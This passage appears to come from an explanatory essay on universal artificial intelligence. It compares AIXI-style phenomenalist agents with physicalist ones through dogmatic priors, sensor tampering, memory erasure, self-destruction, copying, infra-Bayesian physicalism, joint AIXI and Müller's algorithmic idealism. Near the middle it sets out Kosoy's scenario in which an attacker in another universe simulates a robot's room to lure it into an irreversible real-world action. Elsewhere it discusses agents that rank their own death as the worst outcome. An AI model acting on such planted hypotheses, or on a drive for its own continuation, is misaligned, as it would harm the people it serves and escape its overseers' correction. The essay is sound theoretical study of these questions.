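| 0.9 | 0.15 bits | About 6,600 |
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 bits | About 300 |
| $2^{-1000}$ | 1,000 bits | 1 |

The last row is the worrying one, because the bound allows a single disastrous surprise at any time. A short life is also a problem. Leike and Hutter note that if the shortest program for a sequence is longer than $m$ bits, Solomonoff's method doesn't guarantee fewer than $m$ errors in the first $m$ predictions. If a robot takes only 800 one-bit readings, a bound of 1,000 bits doesn't guarantee that it will predict any of them correctly.

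### Forecasts for an action the agent never takes

The bound applies only to readings the agent receives. An agent that never covers its lens gets no readings from a covered lens, so nothing corrects its forecast of them. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own actions, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* points out that AIXI generally doesn't learn the value of actions it doesn't take.

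Leike and Hutter show how bad this can get. They start with any universal prior $\xi$ and any computable policy, such as "always choose Place". They then add an environment $\nu$, which gives exactly the readings that $\xi$ predicts for as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever departs from it, $\nu$ gives a blank observation and a reward of 0 forever. The new prior is

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

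While the agent obeys, $\nu$ and $\xi$ give every reading the same probability, so the odds between them stay at 1 to $\varepsilon$. Leike and Hutter call $\xi'$ a dogmatic prior because the risk of this "hell" can make AIXI conform to any policy.

Suppose the agent faces the apricot choice every day, and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Every day, it gives the hellish environment the same probability, $1/1.01$, or about 0.99. If we scale the best possible future to 1, hanging the photograph is worth at most $0.01/1.01$, or about 0.0099. The agent will keep choosing Place as long as it expects doing so to be worth more than 0.01.

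We can compare it with an agent that has the ordinary prior $\xi$ and also happens to choose Place every day. Suppose $\xi$ forecasts "apricot" with probability 0.9 after either action:

| Prior | "Apricot" after Place | "Apricot" after Picture |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Dogmatic | 0.9 | 0.009 |

The two agents make exactly the same forecasts for every reading they receive, so neither predicts better than the other. They disagree about Picture by a factor of 100, and will keep disagreeing as long as neither tries it.

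Another of Leike and Hutter's priors makes actions seem irrelevant. For an agent that lives $m$ steps, they build a universal computer that uses the first $m$ bits of each program as a mask to scramble the agent's actions. Every mask has the same weight, so the agent's forecasts are the same whatever it does. A robot with this prior would expect the same readings from pressing the switch as from gluing on the card. Leike and Hutter concede that this computer is unnatural, since even its shortest program is longer than $m$ bits.

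A physicalist, too, could believe in a law of nature that punishes anyone who hangs a photograph, and never test it. The dogmatic prior therefore shows that two reasoners can agree about everything they have seen and still disagree about tampering, but it doesn't show that either approach has the better prior.

Leike and Hutter mention extra exploration as a remedy. This works for photographs because the agent can take them down again. I doubt it is a good general policy for an agent that can damage its own sensors, because some experiments would leave it unable to run any more.

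### What a fixed input channel leaves out

Bensinger describes AIXI and its environment as two computers that pass symbols back and forth. The only bridge rule is that if the environment prints a 1, the agent perceives a 1. He objects that a physical environment can do much more to an agent than send it symbols. A volcano can melt the agent's hardware, and a drug can change its memories.

Most sensor tampering still fits the simple picture, because a phenomenalist hypothesis can be any computable rule from actions to readings. If the robot glues a card over its lens, a program can print 1 from then on, so the covered camera's readings are easy to predict, at least after a few trials. If somebody swaps the plugs of a camera and a microphone, a program can print sound where the picture used to be.

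Such an agent can also learn much about its own body. Bensinger grants that a computable relative of AIXI with an outward-facing camera could discover the camera by seeing its shadow, its reflection in a mirror or a cabinet of design documents. AIXI itself could never conclude that it exists, because its hypotheses are programs and no program can compute what AIXI does.

The difficulty arises when the damage is on the agent's side of the channel. Suppose the robot must press one of two switches, only one of which works, and a note on the wall names the working switch. The robot reads the note, but to reach the switches it has to go through a doorway where a strong magnet erases its memory.

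AIXI plans as if it will choose its later actions using its full history, including the note, so it forecasts a reading of 1 with certainty. A physicalist that knows about the magnet expects the robot to guess, so it forecasts 1 with probability 0.5. If the robot could get around the magnet by giving up 0.1 units of value, a physicalist that valued a reading of 1 at one unit would do so, but AIXI wouldn't.

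Both reasoners agree that pressing the correct switch lights the lamp. They give the same forecasts for any fixed sequence of movements, but disagree about whether the robot can carry out the plan "press the switch that the note named". The valuation-only claim is about forecasts under every course of action, so its defender has to decide whether a plan that the robot's hardware can't execute counts as a course of action.

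The robot may not learn from the mistake either. After the magnet, its record no longer contains the note, so a reading of 0 doesn't look like a broken promise.

### When there is no next reading

Destruction is harder to classify. Suppose the robot is about to drop an anvil on its own head. We could let AIXI's programs stop printing, so that some represent the end of the robot's readings. Bensinger argues that this won't help, because an instruction to stop takes extra bits and nothing in the robot's past favours programs that include one. If the instruction "stop when an anvil fills the picture" takes 30 bits, a program that includes it has about a billionth of the weight of the same program without it.

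A physicalist that has watched anvils crush other computers will expect an anvil to do the same to its own. If we count "no reading" as a possible outcome, the physicalist gives it a probability near 1 and AIXI gives it about $2^{-30}$. Their predictions then clearly differ, but AIXI incurs a log loss of only 30 bits, and it can't learn from the error because it has been destroyed. If we don't count "no reading" as an outcome, the physicalist has no forecast to compare with AIXI's.

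Copying creates the opposite problem, because there are too many next readings. Suppose a technician copies the robot's memory into an identical machine, then turns one robot towards a lit lamp and the other towards a dark one. A physicalist can describe the whole procedure and predict that one robot will read 1 and the other 0, but this doesn't give a probability that "the next reading" will be 1.

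An even split seems natural with two robots, but it's impossible in a case Müller (2024) describes in *Algorithmic idealism*. A machine scans you and makes infinitely many copies, each very slightly different from the one before, so the later ones hardly resemble you. Infinitely many equal probabilities can't add up to 1, and Müller thinks present physics doesn't supply any other rule for assigning them.

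### Physicalism without bridge rules

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesian physicalism in 2021, partly to avoid the added complexity of bridge rules. In a hypothesis $(\Phi, \Theta)$, $\Theta$ is a belief about both the physical states in $\Phi$ and the outputs of a fixed collection of programs. It specifies how the physical world would differ if a given program printed 0 instead of 1. "Infra-Bayesian" means that $\Theta$ is a set of probability distributions and that the agent plans for the worst one in the set.

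An operation called the bridge transform then works out which programs the world is running, on the principle that the world must be running a program if the physical state depends on the program's output. Suppose a lamp is lit with probability 0.9 if a program prints 1, and with probability 0.2 if it prints 0. The two distributions have 0.2 in common for "lit" and 0.1 for "dark", so the probability that the world isn't running the program is at most 0.3. If the lamp behaved the same way in both cases, that limit would be 1.

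The agent's own code is one of the programs. If the world runs this code on the history "press, 1", then somewhere in the world the agent has pressed the switch and read a 1. The hypothesis doesn't have to specify which photocell or which arm belongs to the agent, because the agent knows its own code and the transform finds where that code is running. Every hypothesis goes through the same transform, so none needs extra bits for it.

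### Is the cost of a bridge rule soon learned?

Kosoy argues that a difference of 1,000 bits matters little for prediction, because a Solomonoff predictor makes it up after a limited amount of error, but that it does matter for action, as when an agent has to guess a password. Suppose a lock has a 20-bit code and reports only "wrong" or "open". An agent that tries the codes one by one has a total prediction loss of exactly 20 bits by the time the lock opens, because "wrong" is hardly ever a surprise, but it needs about 524,000 attempts on average.

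This shows that a small log loss doesn't guarantee quick success, but not that bridge rules are as hard to learn as passwords. Each wrong guess at a password reveals almost nothing, whereas a moving camera reveals a lot about where it is.

Kosoy also argues that bridge rules make the wrong exceptions short to describe. "Once every pixel is black, everything changes" is a short addition to a program that prints pixels. In a description of particles and fields, the same exception would have to specify one camera in the whole universe. She thinks a phenomenalist would therefore be too unsure of what happens when somebody puts a towel over the lens.

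The size of this effect depends on the stakes. If the exception takes 20 bits to specify, it has about a millionth of the weight of the rule without it. An agent would then cover its lens for a gain of 0.05 units unless the exception predicted a loss of more than about 52,000 units. One trial with the towel would also refute any exception that predicted an immediate change. Many exceptions are possible, so their combined weight could be larger, but the difference seems to me modest and mostly temporary.

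In her most alarming example, a powerful attacker in another universe runs simulations of our robot's room and makes the robot's readings very easy to locate there. If the simulation's bridge rule is 1,000 bits shorter than the true one and the hypotheses are otherwise equally complex, the robot favours the simulation by $2^{1000}$ to 1. Both hypotheses predict the same readings until a moment the attacker chooses. The attacker can promise a large reward for some irreversible action in the real world, and the robot will believe it. When the true reading arrives, the robot incurs a prediction loss of about 1,000 bits, as in the last row of the table.

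The log-loss bound holds throughout this story, so it can't rule the story out. But the story requires the attacker to have a reason to influence our world, and the robot to work out that reason. Kosoy says that physicalist agents could face such attacks too, but she claims that without the penalty for bridge rules, the false hypothesis would no longer be overwhelmingly more likely than the true one.

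She expects physicalist agents to learn faster, but she and Appel hadn't proved any bound on the agents' learning when they published the theory. They did prove that the two approaches agree in a simple case, where a hypothesis has a clean boundary between agent and environment and nobody simulates the agent on histories that don't happen. Translating such a hypothesis into a physicalist one doesn't change the expected loss of any policy, so a robot considering whether to cover its camera would reach the same decision under either approach.

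The two approaches can agree on a translated hypothesis and still have different priors. Translation in either direction has to include the agent's source code, so Kosoy concludes that a highly intelligent agent of either kind gives the other's view a small prior probability. If the code takes a megabyte and can't be shortened, $c$ is about 8 million bits rather than 1,000. AIXI has no finite code to include, so the argument for convergence doesn't apply to it.

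### The monotonicity principle

The monotonicity principle is the theory's restriction that extra computations can never make a universe worse. Suppose an agent cares only about seeing a red room and seeing a green room. A universe where it sees both must be at least as good as one where it sees only red, which must be at least as good as one where it sees neither.

This restriction comes from the hypotheses. The bridge transform can establish that the world is running a program, but never that it isn't, since the program might be running at a smaller scale. The agent plans for the worst case, so it can't assign a lower loss because a computation is absent. If its designers set the loss of an empty universe at 5 and the loss of a universe containing one miserable creature at 8, the agent will treat the empty universe as though its loss were 8 too.

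For an agent that cares only about its own readings, Kosoy and Appel suggest a loss function whose value depends only on the best-off copy. If such an agent wanted a reading of 1, a single copy running in front of a lit lamp would satisfy it, whatever happened to the other copies. Kosoy and Appel call the details of this function somewhat arbitrary, but any selfish agent in their theory must rank death as the worst outcome and can never object to extra copies.

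The objection is that people can imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing. Kosoy concedes this and considers it the strongest objection to the theory. She suggests that people may not be perfect physicalists, that the formalism may be wrong, or that nobody can be certain death is the end. She also considers accepting the consequences. About a year later, she still thought every solution she knew required accepting something strange.

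If the principle is right, a physicalist's hypotheses can't be combined with just any values. The valuation-only claim treats beliefs and values as separate, so we can change one while holding the other fixed. But in a theory with this principle, we can't give a physicalist the values of a phenomenalist that prefers no readings to bad ones.

### AIXI as part of what it predicts

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study "joint AIXI", a smaller departure from AIXI. Ordinary AIXI predicts readings and takes its own actions as given. Joint AIXI applies Solomonoff's method to a single sequence of alternating actions and readings, so its hypotheses also cover its actions.

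Joint AIXI therefore treats its own choices as evidence. Suppose an agent is deciding whether to hang the photograph and considers two hypotheses equally likely. Under "good tape", photographs always stay up and agents like this one hang them with probability 0.9. Under "bad tape", photographs always fall and such agents hang them with probability 0.1. Ordinary AIXI forecasts "apricot" after Picture with probability 0.5. Joint AIXI first updates on having chosen Picture, so its forecast is 0.9.

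The two agents can have identical utilities and still make different choices. If a reading of "apricot" is worth 1 unit and a safe alternative is worth 0.7, joint AIXI hangs the photograph and ordinary AIXI doesn't. Whether the higher forecast is a mistake depends on whether an agent should treat its own acts as evidence, which decision theorists have long disputed.

Wyeth and Hutter also prove that joint AIXI's forecasts can be much worse than AIXI's, even in perhaps the simplest possible environment, where each reading copies the action just taken. For some infinite sequence of actions, the total probability that joint AIXI gives to the correct readings falls towards zero, so its log loss grows without limit. AIXI's mixture gives the copying environment a fixed positive weight, which keeps AIXI's log loss below a constant. No value of $c$ is therefore large enough for this pair of predictors.

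An adversary has to choose the actions in that proof, and no computer program could generate them. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would choose such actions itself. The result refutes the assumption that an embedded predictor always stays within some fixed number of bits of a Cartesian one, but it may never affect a working agent.

In Solomonoff's distribution, the probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop printing. If we rescale them to add up to 1, joint AIXI eventually learns any deterministic environment that keeps producing readings, whatever actions the agent takes. Wyeth and Hutter think this probably doesn't extend to environments that involve chance, though the question is open. They also describe a mixture that updates each hypothesis's weight using only its forecasts of readings, given the actions. Its total loss never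 exceeds joint AIXI's or ordinary AIXI's by more than a constant, so an agent can consider hypotheses that explain its actions without predicting much worse than either.

They regard another design, reflective AIXI, as an excellent approach. Its hypotheses can use an oracle that answers questions about machines that use the same oracle. The agent can therefore include machines like itself among its hypotheses, and it no longer has to treat its own actions as an adversary's. The main limitation is that the design still assumes unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to its own hardware.

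### A phenomenalist theory that departs from physics

Physicalists made most of the objections in these disputes, usually about what a phenomenalist fails to predict. Müller argues from the other side with his algorithmic idealism, which starts with the question of what you should expect to experience next and does not postulate an external world.

The theory's first postulate is that at any moment you are in a "self state", an abstract pattern that includes everything relevant to your past and future. The second is that you then move to another self state at random, with the probabilities that a universal method of induction would give. Müller argues that an agent governed by these rules will usually find itself in what looks like an external world with simple, probabilistic laws. He therefore expects the theory to make the same forecasts as physics for ordinary experiments, which should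 include putting a photograph in front of a camera.

The two approaches make different forecasts in stranger cases. Some cosmological models predict that random fluctuations produce vast numbers of "Boltzmann brains", which briefly match a human brain, including false memories. Suppose there are $10^{100}$ of these for every ordinary brain in your present state. If you count brains and treat them all as equally likely to be you, you should be almost certain that you are a fluctuation, and probably expect to see hot radiation next. Müller says you should never bet on this, however many Boltzmann brains there are. In his theory, you are the pattern that all these brains share, and the regularities in that pattern make ordinary experience the likely continuation.

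Müller points out that the counting rule isn't part of physics. A cosmological model gives the number of brains, but deriving expectations from that number requires an additional principle. A physicalist who rejected that principle would make no prediction here for Müller to contradict.

Müller challenges common physicalist expectations more directly when he claims that shutting down a computer simulation doesn't generally end the experiences of the people in it. AIXI expects readings to continue after the anvil falls, and Bensinger considers this a defect. Müller's theory has a similar consequence for the simulated person, but he presents it as a prediction.

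This could change what a person does. Suppose two simulated people both want a long series of pleasant readings, and each can pay to keep the computer running. One expects the readings to stop after a shutdown, and the other expects them to continue. The first has a much stronger reason to pay, although their values are the same.

It is hard to see how an experiment could settle their disagreement. Müller discusses a dying patient who has arranged for a company to scan his brain and run it as a simulation. If we ask the simulated patient whether he woke up from his deathbed, he will say yes both if the original patient survived and if a copy with false memories replaced him. Only the patient could ever check the true answer, if there is one, and the doctor in Müller's story thinks there isn't.

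Müller's framework also allows many theories, depending on the set of self states and the method of induction. An agent couldn't simply calculate its own future from any of them, because it doesn't know its complete self state. It would have to rely on general results or on partial knowledge of its own pattern.
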